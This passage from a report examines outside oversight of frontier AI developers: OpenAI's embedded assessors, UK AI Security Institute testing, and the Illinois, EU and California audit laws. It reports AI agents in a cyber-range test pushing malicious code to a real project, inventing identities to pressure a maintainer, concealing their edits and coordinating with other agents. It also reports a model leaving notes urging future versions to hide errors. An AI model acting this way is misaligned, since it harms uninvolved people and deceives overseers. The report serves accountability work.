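| Access | Selected models, checkpoints, training data, monitoring records and staff | Samples of checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | A few models with raw chains of thought; selected tests, transcripts and safety documents | "Deep access" to internal models and systems |
| Payment | Not reported | Not reported for this work; METR takes no fee for risk assessments | No fee; OpenAI provides computing, devices and workspace | Not reported |
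| Publication | Two reports, subject to redaction | Not reported | One report, subject to redaction, with no results on internal-only models | Lessons and findings as the work proceeds |

Apollo's question is the broadest. It will examine four claims that OpenAI would like to be able to make:

- Training did not give models a reason to subvert their developers.
- Demanding tests and red-teaming don't bring out such behaviour.
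- Models haven't attempted it while OpenAI was using them internally.
- If a model reasoned about subversion, someone could detect it.

The claim about detection supports the one about internal use, because a clean record means little if nobody could have seen the behaviour. There is also some evidence of the danger. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* cites OpenAI's finding that GPT-5.6 Sol left notes during training advising its future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users.

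METR will examine a single, very important training run. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behaviour is rewarded, so the records may show when bad behaviour began to earn rewards. METR can set its own priorities within the run. OpenAI admits in a footnote that this is narrower than the broad survey of misbehaviour METR proposed in October. METR and OpenAI have also agreed in principle on a wider assessment of OpenAI's monitoring, but not on its scope.

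Transluce will examine the tests OpenAI uses after a model's main training to look for deception, manipulation and reward hacking (collecting a reward without doing the intended task). Its work could show that a reassuring score comes from a poor test, which an evaluator that ran only its own new tests might miss. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* warns that the group's access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access.

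Goodfire's work is hard to describe as independent oversight. Its researchers will help monitor and debug training runs, and their findings are mainly for OpenAI's own research staff. In a later post on thezvi, Mowshowitz wrote that this looked a lot like contract work. He also noted a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had refused. The work may well make models safer, but it will do less to help outsiders judge OpenAI.

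### The working rules

OpenAI says it developed its protocols with input from the assessors to balance deep access against security, confidentiality and the integrity of their work. Each engagement starts with an agreed scope, and OpenAI then provides the access it thinks that scope requires.

OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo if sharing it would be technically infeasible, create a security risk or expose intellectual property. It has promised not to withhold anything just because it would look bad. Transluce can ask for more access during its six weeks, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions. That should discourage OpenAI from refusing reasonable requests without explanation, though it doesn't oblige the company to grant them.

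Transluce's staff will work at OpenAI's offices with equipment the company supplies. OpenAI first screens them for security and confidentiality problems and conflicts of interest. It has reason to check that a visitor doesn't also work for a competitor, but a company could use such a check to keep out a persistent critic. Transluce doesn't say in its announcement what happens if OpenAI rejects someone.

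Transluce can take disagreements about access or redactions to its contact at OpenAI, then to executives and the board's Safety and Security Committee. It can also go directly to the committee if necessary. The committee will receive Transluce's complete, unredacted findings. This partly fills a gap in OpenAI's internal oversight by giving directors evidence about the company's alignment tests that did not come from its executives. But the arrangement covers only Transluce's subject, and the published terms don't require the committee to reply.

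### When an employee mentions a problem

Apollo can publish what its staff learn in conversation only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it by other means.

Suppose an OpenAI engineer tells an Apollo researcher that, for one week in October, a monitor wasn't recording what some internal agents did. This would matter to Apollo's work because OpenAI couldn't be sure that those agents had behaved well that week.

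Apollo can talk to employees on an OpenAI-approved list, and it can suggest names. If someone who isn't on the list approaches an assessor, the assessor has to involve OpenAI before they discuss anything of substance, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), an NPR report. An engineer who wanted to keep the conversation from managers might decide not to continue it.

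If the engineer is on the list, Apollo can ask OpenAI to attest to the missing week. What it may publish depends on the answer:

- If OpenAI attests, Apollo can report the gap. OpenAI can still ask it to remove confidential details, such as which systems the agents were using.
- If OpenAI declines, Apollo can't report what the engineer said. It can say that OpenAI declined an attestation and explain how this limits its conclusions. Readers might learn that Apollo couldn't reach a firm view on internal use, without learning that a monitor had failed.
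- If Apollo finds the gap itself, for example because the monitoring records have no entries for that week, it can report the gap without an attestation. OpenAI could still request redaction of the confidential evidence.

Apollo's access is limited to agreed claims, models and periods. If the agreed period ended in September, Apollo might not be able to get the October records, and could then publish only with OpenAI's attestation.

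The rule is sensible because employees can be wrong, and an offhand remark about a monitor might concern a test version that nobody relied on. A formal statement also commits the company, which would find a false attestation harder to explain away than a misunderstanding in casual conversation. However, a request for attestation may reveal who talked. If only three engineers know about the missing week and one of them has just met Apollo, managers could easily guess who it was. After the October dismissals, an engineer might reasonably want a promise that talking won't have consequences, and none of the published terms include one.

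### Does OpenAI have a veto?

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI has the "final say on much of what is being investigated" and can set different terms for each assessor. The article discloses that Mother Jones' parent company has sued OpenAI for copyright infringement.

The assessors' own announcements support the claim that OpenAI can keep them from investigating something. OpenAI has to agree to the scope, approves Transluce's team, decides on Transluce's requests for more access and chooses which employees Apollo may interview.

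Transluce has editorial control of its report. Apollo can publish its own conclusions, and OpenAI can't request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Both can explain how redactions affected their work. These terms don't support a claim that OpenAI can veto conclusions, and they are clearly better than those of the summer pilot, under which METR and Redwood couldn't independently disclose what OpenAI had removed.

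Apollo's attestation rule and the ban on Transluce publishing any results on internal-only models can still work much like vetoes on particular facts. Transluce will have access to at least one internal-only model. If Transluce found that OpenAI's tests worked well for released models but badly for an unreleased one, the board committee would hear both findings, while the public would hear only the reassuring one. This could be a serious omission because unreleased models are often a developer's most capable.

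### Comparison with Anthropic

| | OpenAI's agreements | Anthropic's arrangement with METR |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses what is examined? | OpenAI and each assessor agree on a specific scope | METR assesses Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices |
| What can evaluators see? | Selected models and records | Roughly what Anthropic's risk teams see, with three exceptions |
| Whom can they talk to? | Apollo: approved staff, and others once OpenAI is involved | Staff can share information as they would with a colleague, with the same exceptions |
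| How long do they stay? | Transluce six weeks; Apollo four months | No end date reported |
| Who pays? | Transluce takes no fee; terms not reported for the others | METR uses its own funding |
| Who controls publication? | Apollo and Transluce write their own conclusions; OpenAI can request redaction of confidential information | METR writes its own conclusions; Anthropic can redact narrow, predefined categories |
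| Who must act on a finding? | No duty reported; Transluce's full report goes to a board committee | Not reported |

The companies differ most in their defaults for sharing information. Anthropic's staff can share anything the company hasn't excluded, while OpenAI's assessors generally see only what the company has selected for their question. OpenAI's assessors are therefore more likely to lack access to information about an unexpected problem, and they would have to know enough about the problem to ask for more.

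OpenAI's arrangements have some advantages over Anthropic's. OpenAI has given this level of access to more organisations, with different skills, than Anthropic has. Transluce also has a published route to OpenAI's board, while no such route has been reported for METR at Anthropic.

Anthropic and OpenAI are especially protective of their model designs. Anthropic withholds its designs from METR, and OpenAI suspected its three researchers of leaking designs. But Balesni had warned that a new design could make a model's reasoning harder to read. Apollo will examine whether reasoning about subversion is detectable in selected OpenAI models. If OpenAI withholds the designs, Apollo may find it difficult to say whether its answer would hold for the next model.

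### A first phase or a retreat

Korbak thinks the November terms show that Altman's promise was "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". Balesni says that in his last week at OpenAI he watched outside auditors negotiate over small improvements in access. He says he asked colleagues why this was necessary when Altman had already promised employee-like access, and nobody had a good answer. Both men have a grievance against OpenAI, but the published terms support their account of how far the access falls short of Altman's promise, and Transluce says much the same about its own access.

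Von Arx told NPR that the scopes were very narrow and that only two of the four assessors seemed to have permission to talk to employees. She also complained that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work. An assessor with that access might find a concern that nobody had thought to report. OpenAI's announcement mentions discussions with researchers in general terms, so the number of assessors who can speak to staff is less certain than the lack of Slack access.

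Mowshowitz mainly objects that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. For example, Apollo might establish that models had not tried to subvert their developers, but not ask whether managers had followed the company's rules for releasing them. Policy advocate Nathan Calvin thought METR's task was extremely narrow, but he considered the collaborations a reasonable first step towards broader ones. Mowshowitz also welcomed the choice of assessors and pointed out that nobody had forced OpenAI to work with them. ITPro gives more weight to political pressure, since OpenAI said the agreements would also support its commitments under the White House accord.

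OpenAI responds that this is only the first phase. It told NPR that embedded evaluations have no established standards yet and that it expects its relationships with the assessors to deepen. Assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list and can request formal statements about what they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said the company was opening some of its most sensitive tools and models where they mattered most for checking safety claims. Starting small also limits the damage if a visitor leaks something. OpenAI had particular reason to fear leaks that autumn because, according to The Free Press Journal, police had recently arrested a man for allegedly bugging sensitive discussions in its meeting rooms.

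Starting cautiously is easier to defend than using the word "employee-like" in September. Apollo calls its pilot an ambitious first step towards broader rights of access and disclosure. Transluce and OpenAI plan to follow their pilot with an assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, but they have not settled the details. It would cover more models and examine how test results influence decisions to release them.

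## Testing by the UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute is part of the British government, but it needs developers' permission to examine them, just as private organisations such as METR and OpenAI's four assessors do. The government founded it in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it in February 2025 to emphasise security threats such as cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. It does research and has no regulatory powers. Leading developers voluntarily let it test their models before release (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*).

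This access has sometimes included much more than an early look at a finished model. According to *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026), Anthropic said in September 2025 that it had given government researchers access to its systems at several stages of development, as well as to non-public configurations and internal security information. The researchers tried to get around early versions of the safeguards, which Anthropic then improved using their findings.

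### What a state tester has

Taxpayers fund the institute, while private evaluators have to raise money from donors or clients. In October 2026 the government promised the institute another £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. That is more than twice the commitments METR reported raising over six months.

The institute needs the money partly because its experts could earn far more at a developer. *How the EU and UK Can Learn From Anthropic's Mythos* (Farrell, 2026) reports that officials counted the experts' pay as research spending, which let the institute offer double the normal civil service salary, though AI companies still pay considerably more.

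A state tester can also consult security agencies, whose knowledge of weapons programmes or foreign hackers may be classified. An official with the right clearance can ask an expert whether a model's answer about a pathogen would help a real attacker, while a private evaluator may have to guess.

Findings can reach ministers quickly. The institute published its cyber tests of Claude Mythos Preview within six days of Anthropic announcing the model in April 2026. Two days later, the government wrote to British business leaders about the increased risk and what they should do about it.

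### The simulated network attack

For these tests the institute used a cyber range, a simulated computer network built for practice attacks, where an AI agent works on its own towards a goal such as finding protected data. The institute's simulated attack on a company's network has 32 steps, and Mythos Preview was the first model to complete them all. AI minister Kanishka Narayan called the model the "most capable model we've ever evaluated for cyber", as quoted in City AM's *AI security officials test Anthropic cyber threat*.

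A long chain of steps is hard to complete because one failure can end the attack. If an agent had a 90% chance of completing each step, and the steps were independent, it would finish all 32 only about 3% of the time. At 98% per step, it would finish about half the time. This example is simplified, since real agents can often retry a failed step, but it shows how a modest gain in reliability could turn a model that almost never finishes into one that often does.

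A first completion doesn't show how often such an attack would succeed, and a simulated network may be easier to attack than a real one with staff watching for intruders.

Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to selected organisations, but this may only delay wider access to similar capabilities. The AI Security Institute found that two open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at cyber tasks as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025.

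### A test that reached real people

*Incident Report* (2026) describes what went wrong when the AI Security Institute compared an existing cyber range with a new one in July. The Institute gave the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' cyber filters to measure the models' full abilities. On 28 July, its security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test machine. They found that an agent had proposed malicious code to a real open-source software project, and stopped every run within an hour of the alert.

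The institute then reviewed all 122 runs and found 19 unsanctioned actions:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

A Mythos 5 agent carried out most of the actions as part of one long effort. It researched the software project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press a maintainer to accept the code. When someone publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code. The agent also sent messages and files to other people to try to get them or their AI coding tools to run something malicious. Another agent posted public notes offering help to agents working on the same task, and later agents found and used what it had left behind.

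The runs weren't independent because agents shared material in this way, so the rates of 21% for Mythos 5 and 3% for GPT-5.6 Sol are only a rough guide to how the two models compare. The other five models averaged about nine runs each, too few to rule out the same behavior in any of them.

The institute had not told the agents to leave real people alone, because it had not thought this necessary for models with alignment training. A mistake in the instructions also led some agents to believe that the task had no legitimate solution. OpenAI's agents had faced truly impossible tasks before they attacked Hugging Face. But impossible tasks can't fully explain the misbehavior, since some of the institute's agents misbehaved even when they had everything they needed. The institute is unsure when the agents understood that they were acting in the real world.

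The institute found no resulting real-world harm, though it says some actions had a limited effect in contained circumstances. Neither the maintainer nor the strangers who received messages had agreed to take part in a safety test, and someone had to work out that the code was malicious. The institute concedes that harm was narrowly avoided in several cases and that avoiding it depended on people being vigilant. Testers need realistic conditions to learn whether a model can do damage, but those conditions also give the model more opportunity to do damage. OpenAI, Anthropic and the institute all faced this problem in the same summer.

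The institute now requires a specific justification for giving agents internet access. It is adding finer network controls to its cyber ranges, monitoring that can block actions during a run, and checks that each task has a legitimate solution. It also worked with GitHub, which hosted the project, to remove what the agents had left and notify the users they had contacted. It planned an independent review by METR, but the institute is one of METR's funders, so that review would also have an independence problem.

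Anthropic acknowledged that failures in security controls and in the model's behaviour both contributed. Ticong reports that it paused some outside cyber evaluations and tightened containment and monitoring. In a later simulation, Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30% of runs, down from roughly 80% for Mythos 5. Anthropic cautioned that the simulation doesn't predict real-world behaviour, but 30% is still far too high for a tester to rely on the model to avoid such actions.

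### The dispute over Mythos 5.1

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to selected American organisations on 1 September 2026 without first giving the institute access. IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* reports that this was the first time Anthropic had excluded the institute from its pre-release tests.

The Financial Times first reported the story the following week. Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, a Russian-language account of the Financial Times article, cites a British government source who said national security officials feared that the institute would stop getting the newest models. Some officials suspected that Anthropic had held back Mythos 5.1 at the Trump administration's request but had no confirmation.

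The suspicion was reasonable. In June the US government had used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, after it learned of a way around their safeguards. By mid-July, Constantin (2026) was reporting in *The White House is now deciding who gets access* that the administration dictated which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. But the institute had tested Mythos 5, which Anthropic also restricted to selected American organisations, so the limits on customers don't explain why it didn't test the next version.

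Anthropic declined to comment to the Financial Times. At launch it had said it was coordinating with the US government to expand access to more domestic and international partners "as quickly as possible". It gave the institute no explanation, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. The pause in outside cyber evaluations after the July incident might be part of the reason, but that is speculation.

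Anthropic made Fable 5.1, which has the same underlying model, generally available. The institute could presumably test it as any customer could, but it would mostly learn about the safeguards, and it would find any faults too late for Anthropic to fix them before launch.

The British government played the problem down. The Cabinet Office said the institute was still working closely with Anthropic and had just tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release. LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’* reports that when an opposition leader raised the report in the Commons, Prime Minister Andy Burnham replied that AI posed risks to national security but could help keep the country safer. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged the missing model in a letter to a parliamentary committee. He wrote that "trusted relationships" still let the institute test models that represented industry-wide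 jumps in capability, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*.

On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the institute until the US government had tested them. A senior official said the administration wanted to secure American systems first, and that this had been its policy "with every new frontier model". That claim is hard to reconcile with the institute's early access to Astra, unless American testers had already finished testing it. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) links the request to Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which the companies had released two days earlier.

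The administration dropped the request in October after Narayan lobbied against it. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* states as fact that the request had led Anthropic to withhold Mythos 5.1. This is plausible, but Anthropic has not confirmed it. Narayan said he was very confident that the institute could test the latest generation of models, but it is unclear whether he meant Mythos 5.1 as well. Asked how long the arrangement would last, he said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", as quoted in NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*.

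A voluntary arrangement can fail even if the developer is willing, because another government may object. A British law requiring access might not have solved this, since Anthropic could then have faced conflicting demands from the British and US governments.

### The American centre

The United States has a similar body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, in the Department of Commerce. It began as the US AI Safety Institute and took its present name in June 2025. In August 2024 it signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to major new models before and after release. The agreements were voluntary and gave the centre no power to stop a release. That autumn it tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet jointly with the British institute.

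In 2026, the US government influenced releases largely through export controls and requests that the companies had good reason to honour. In October, President Trump's new AI task force added that developers must report security incidents involving their models, according to The Business Times' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*. None of these measures gives officials a right to inspect a developer. They can use an export ban to keep a model away from foreigners without learning how the developer tested it.

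### Would a government go easy on a developer?

Governments often want something from the companies they test. In April 2026, while the institute was testing Mythos Preview, British officials hoped to persuade Anthropic to expand in the UK. In October, OpenAI and Anthropic promised up to £200 million in model credits for a new government biosecurity laboratory, according to Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns*.

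People also move between government and AI developers. Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the Prime Minister, now leads Anthropic's international affairs (Reid, 2026, *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab*). He planned to keep chairing ARIA, a public research funding agency. Committee chair Chi Onwurah called this a "clear conflict of interest" in a letter to Narayan (House of Commons, 2026, *AI safety and ARIA governance*). The case shows how close officials and developers can be, although ARIA doesn't test models for the government.

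A government that wants AI for its armed forces might be too lenient with a supplier it needs or unfairly hard on one that refuses its terms. Anthropic refused to allow its technology in fully autonomous weapons, and the Trump administration tried to designate the company a supply-chain risk, but a federal judge blocked the move. Farrell notes that the White House was nevertheless reportedly seeking Mythos for government agencies by April.

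The UK AI Security Institute's published findings don't seem lenient. It named the models responsible for the July incident and admitted its own mistakes. It later found that GPT-6 Astra had carried out unauthorised attacks, which was awkward for OpenAI, whose own test had found none. The institute also reportedly found serious weaknesses that could have helped someone develop biological weapons, and the developer fixed them before launch.

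In November, the institute's directors wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham about the whole industry, warning that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for substantially more capable systems (De Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, quoted in The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*). Burnham asked the institute to publish the letter.

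These findings are decent evidence of independence, but some carried less risk for the institute than others. Calling a model the most capable hacker yet tested is a warning, but it's also good publicity for the developer. A letter criticising every company is unlikely to make any one of them withdraw the institute's access. None of the findings told the public that a particular model was unsafe to release while its developer insisted otherwise, which would have taken more courage.

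Strict testing also requires someone with the power to act on the results. Farrell argues that Britain's response to Mythos lacked enforcement, and wants to combine the institute's expertise with compulsory powers like the European Commission's. Onwurah asked Narayan in September whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient. The following month, MPs questioned OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind about how they work with the institute, as described in the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026).

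Burnham has since called for an international agreement that would let independent experts check how developers manage risks. In the meantime, he has asked the companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with independent evaluation, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*.

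## Audits required by law or promised in an accord

Almost every outside examination described so far depended on a developer's consent. From 2028, Illinois will require the largest AI developers to hire an independent auditor every year.

An audit requires more than a test result. Suppose a tester finds that a monitor catches 90% of the forbidden actions an AI agent attempts. To judge whether the developer has done anything wrong, an auditor also needs a standard, such as the developer's published promise to catch 95%, and evidence that the company really uses the monitor that was tested. The auditor can then conclude that the company broke its promise, and sign that conclusion for someone entitled to rely on it, such as a regulator or an insurer.

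Brundage and colleagues want auditors to check a developer's claims and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice. Their audits would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the AI, theft or tampering, and social effects such as addiction to AI, a much wider range than the Illinois law covers.

### Four levels of assurance

Two auditors can reach the same conclusion on very different grounds. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show readers how much an audit could have missed. In a hypothetical case, a developer claims that it monitors all of its internal AI agents, and an audit could miss that one research team has quietly switched its monitor off.

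- At AAL-1, the auditor mostly studies a particular system and relies heavily on what the company provides. The auditor might find that the monitor works badly, but would probably not learn about the team.
- At AAL-2, the auditor sees more private information, relies less on the company's statements and looks at the company as a whole. By comparing monitoring records with records of computer use, the auditor might notice that some agents were missing.
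- At AAL-3, the auditor takes still less for granted, and might check whether the records of computer use were themselves complete.
- At AAL-4, the auditor can rule out any deception serious enough to matter, including forged records.

Brundage and colleagues rate the best practice as of January 2026 at AAL-1. They recommend that level for frontier developers in general, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for those with the most advanced models. The investigators of the Hugging Face break-in made one AAL-3-type check when they traced random messages to see which transcripts were missing, but they did so for only a single incident.

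They also want every conclusion to include the conditions under which it holds, and to lapse automatically when those conditions change. For example, an auditor's approval of a monitor in March would not cover a replacement installed in April.

### The annual audit in Illinois

The Illinois Senate passed SB 315 by 52 votes to 5 and the House by 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026 despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to state laws of this kind.

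The audit rule in Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies to "large frontier developers", companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ mathematical operations, counting later fine-tuning, and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The act covers only catastrophic risk, meaning the risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage to property. The model must contribute by giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping its developer's or user's control.

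The act comes into force in stages, so news reports and law firms give different starting dates. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, when large developers must register with the state's emergency management agency. From 1 January 2028, they must also publish a safety framework. The duty to hire an auditor begins that same day or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later. The act sets no deadline for the auditor to finish, so the first report may not become public until well into 2028 or later.

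The auditor checks compliance with one section of the act. That section requires a developer to:

- publish a framework on ten subjects, including its danger thresholds, the security of its unreleased weights and the risks of internal deployment
- follow that framework
- publish a report with each new frontier model
- send the state regular summaries of its assessments of risk from internal deployment
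- make no materially false statements about catastrophic risk

The required audit covers the duties to report incidents and protect whistleblowers only as far as the framework does, because those duties are in other sections.

The audit report must state whether the developer has substantially complied, and describe and explain any material deviation. It must assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether senior staff have enough power to carry out the framework. It must also describe the auditor's methods, evidence and conflicts of interest, and the lead auditor must sign it.

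The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor must have experience employing or contracting specialists in frontier model safety. But the act doesn't define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether an auditor could also sell consulting services to the developer. It also has no cooling-off period for people who move between auditor and developer.

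Auditors can see all materials reasonably necessary for their work, including unredacted versions of anything the developer has published. The developer may make them read sensitive documents on its premises and forbid them to take notes or copies. The act doesn't mention interviews with staff, but an auditor could try to negotiate them. A good auditor probably would, since documents alone are unlikely to show that a team has switched off its monitor.

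Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The developer can remove trade secrets and details that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must describe what kind of information it removed and why. The emergency management agency and the attorney general also receive a redacted copy, which is surprising because officials could read the full report without publishing it. The act also exempts any unredacted audit report they hold from freedom of information requests, so legislators seem to have expected that officials might sometimes have one. Brundage and colleagues recommend giving the full report to the company's board and, in some cases, to regulators.

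Only the attorney general can sue. A developer that skips the audit, fails to report a critical incident or breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For the smallest company covered, $1 million is about 0.2% of annual revenue. A public finding of non-compliance may well worry developers more than the penalty. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), written by a law firm for its clients, warns that an audit report could guide regulators and become evidence in later lawsuits. It also advises companies to review the role of legal privilege in their audits, which could reduce the number of documents an auditor sees.

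### Following a framework that may be inadequate

An auditor in Illinois will determine whether a developer keeps the commitments in its framework, but the act does not require an assessment of whether those commitments are adequate.

Suppose a framework requires stronger security once a model can complete 80% of a set of hacking tasks. A new model completes 75%, and the developer releases it with ordinary security. The auditor would find that the developer had complied, and would have no duty to consider whether a model that completes 75% of the tasks is already dangerous or whether the tasks are a poor measure of danger.

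The developer can also change the promise without the state's approval, as long as it publishes any material change and a justification within 30 days. In version 3 of its safety policy, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally. If the law had been in force then, an auditor would have started checking compliance with the new version.

When METR reviewed Anthropic's risk report in May 2026, it judged whether the company's evidence supported its conclusion. An Illinois auditor, by contrast, might confirm only that Anthropic had carried out and published the assessment it promised.

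Some provisions give a more demanding auditor grounds to object. The framework has to describe how the developer incorporates national and international standards and industry best practice, so an auditor can object if the developer claims to follow a standard and doesn't. The ban on misleading statements may apply to a developer that badly overstates its evidence, though it exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

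Legislators had a decent reason not to set a capability threshold themselves. There is no agreement on how capable a model must be before it is too dangerous to release, and a threshold written into law in 2026 might be useless by the first audit in 2028. A published framework at least lets outside experts criticise the company's promises while the auditor checks whether it keeps them. But a developer can reduce its risk of a penalty by promising less.

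### The European rules

The European Union's AI Act applies to companies that offer their models in the EU, wherever the companies are based. It requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. The European Commission can therefore question both whether a developer has followed its own plan and whether its measures are adequate.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice sets out one voluntary way to comply with the EU AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it in the summer of 2025, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused. The act still binds companies that don't sign, but they have to show compliance in some other way.

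Charnock and colleagues quote the central duty, which is to "ensure that adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations". There are two main exceptions. A signatory doesn't need outside evaluators if its model is at least as safe, for the risk in question, as a model that has already been through the process. It also doesn't need them if it searched early, for example with a public call lasting 20 business days, and found nobody qualified. In that case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. Both exceptions are reasonable in principle, but the developer is the first to judge whether each applies. A company that offers poor terms may also attract few good evaluators.

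These evaluators test what models can do but don't audit the company, so their evaluations would not reveal that managers had ignored the results.

The Code promises evaluators "appropriate" access, which can mean best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* turns these vague terms into three access levels:

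| Level | Access to the model | Information | When it might be enough | Term in the Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box: inputs and outputs, sometimes the chain of thought | Minimal | Minor updates and models that pose little risk | Best practice |
| AL2 | Grey-box: some internal data, such as the probabilities the model gives to possible next words | Substantial | Models with a significant jump in ability | State of the art |
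| AL3 | White-box: full internal activity and permission to train the model further | Comprehensive | Step changes in ability, or releases that depend on the evaluation | More innovative |

An AL1 evaluator can find dangerous answers that the model gives readily. An AL2 evaluator can measure more precisely how close the model came to giving other answers, and can use the developer's own test results to look for blind spots. An AL3 evaluator can also try to bring out abilities that the model conceals, although the British sandbagging game showed that even this may fail. Short testing periods also limit what evaluators can find. Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5, which left little time to fix a faulty test and rerun it.

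These levels don't measure the same thing as the assurance levels. An evaluator with AL3 access to a model could still know almost nothing about how the company monitors its agents. The match with the Code's wording is only a proposal, and regulators may interpret "appropriate" differently.

The Commission has had enforcement powers over these models since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access to the source code if necessary, when the documents don't settle whether the developer complies or when the Commission is investigating a systemic risk. It can also require a developer to restrict or withdraw a model. Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI and auditors in Illinois have no comparable authority.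 Models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

### California and New York

Three states now regulate frontier developers. The laws are similar in outline, and only Illinois requires an audit.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; audits from 2028 |
| Deaths or serious injuries that count as a catastrophe | More than 50 | 100 | More than 50 |
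| Deadline to report a critical incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Annual independent audit | No | No | Yes |

On 9 September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405, which establish a framework for verifying independent AI auditors but do not require developers to hire one. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* describes both laws in detail.

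AB 1405 will require anyone who sells or carries out audits of AI companies' compliance with state law to register from 2029. Its independence rules are stricter than those in Illinois. An auditor must turn down the work if any financial, business or employment interest could reasonably be expected to impair its objectivity, and it must not evaluate its own earlier work. It also can't assign anyone who was materially responsible for the subject of the audit at the audited company in the past 12 months. Accenture would find it hard to meet the first rule if it wanted to audit Anthropic, because it has a joint business selling Claude. The state can remove an auditor from the register for breaking the rules.

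SB 813 creates a higher, voluntary tier of "independent verification organizations", which must prove their expertise to the state. If someone sues a developer over harm caused by its model, the developer's having had an audit by one of these organizations is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. Developers may therefore hire an auditor to gain a partial defence in court, though this doesn't necessarily give them a reason to choose a strict one. The office of Senator McNerney, the bill's author, says it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

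Nine days after signing the two laws, Newsom ordered officials to implement them faster. They must publish the criteria for the higher tier by 1 May 2027. Mondaq gives both 1 May and 1 December 2027 as the opening date of the register. Newsom also asked for recommendations by 16 November 2026 on placing verifiers inside frontier developers, having them check safety frameworks and risk assessments, and creating a "kill switch" for frontier models that the state could verify. The proposal to place official verifiers inside developers is still under study, but of all these American measures it would come closest to the resident inspectors at nuclear plants.

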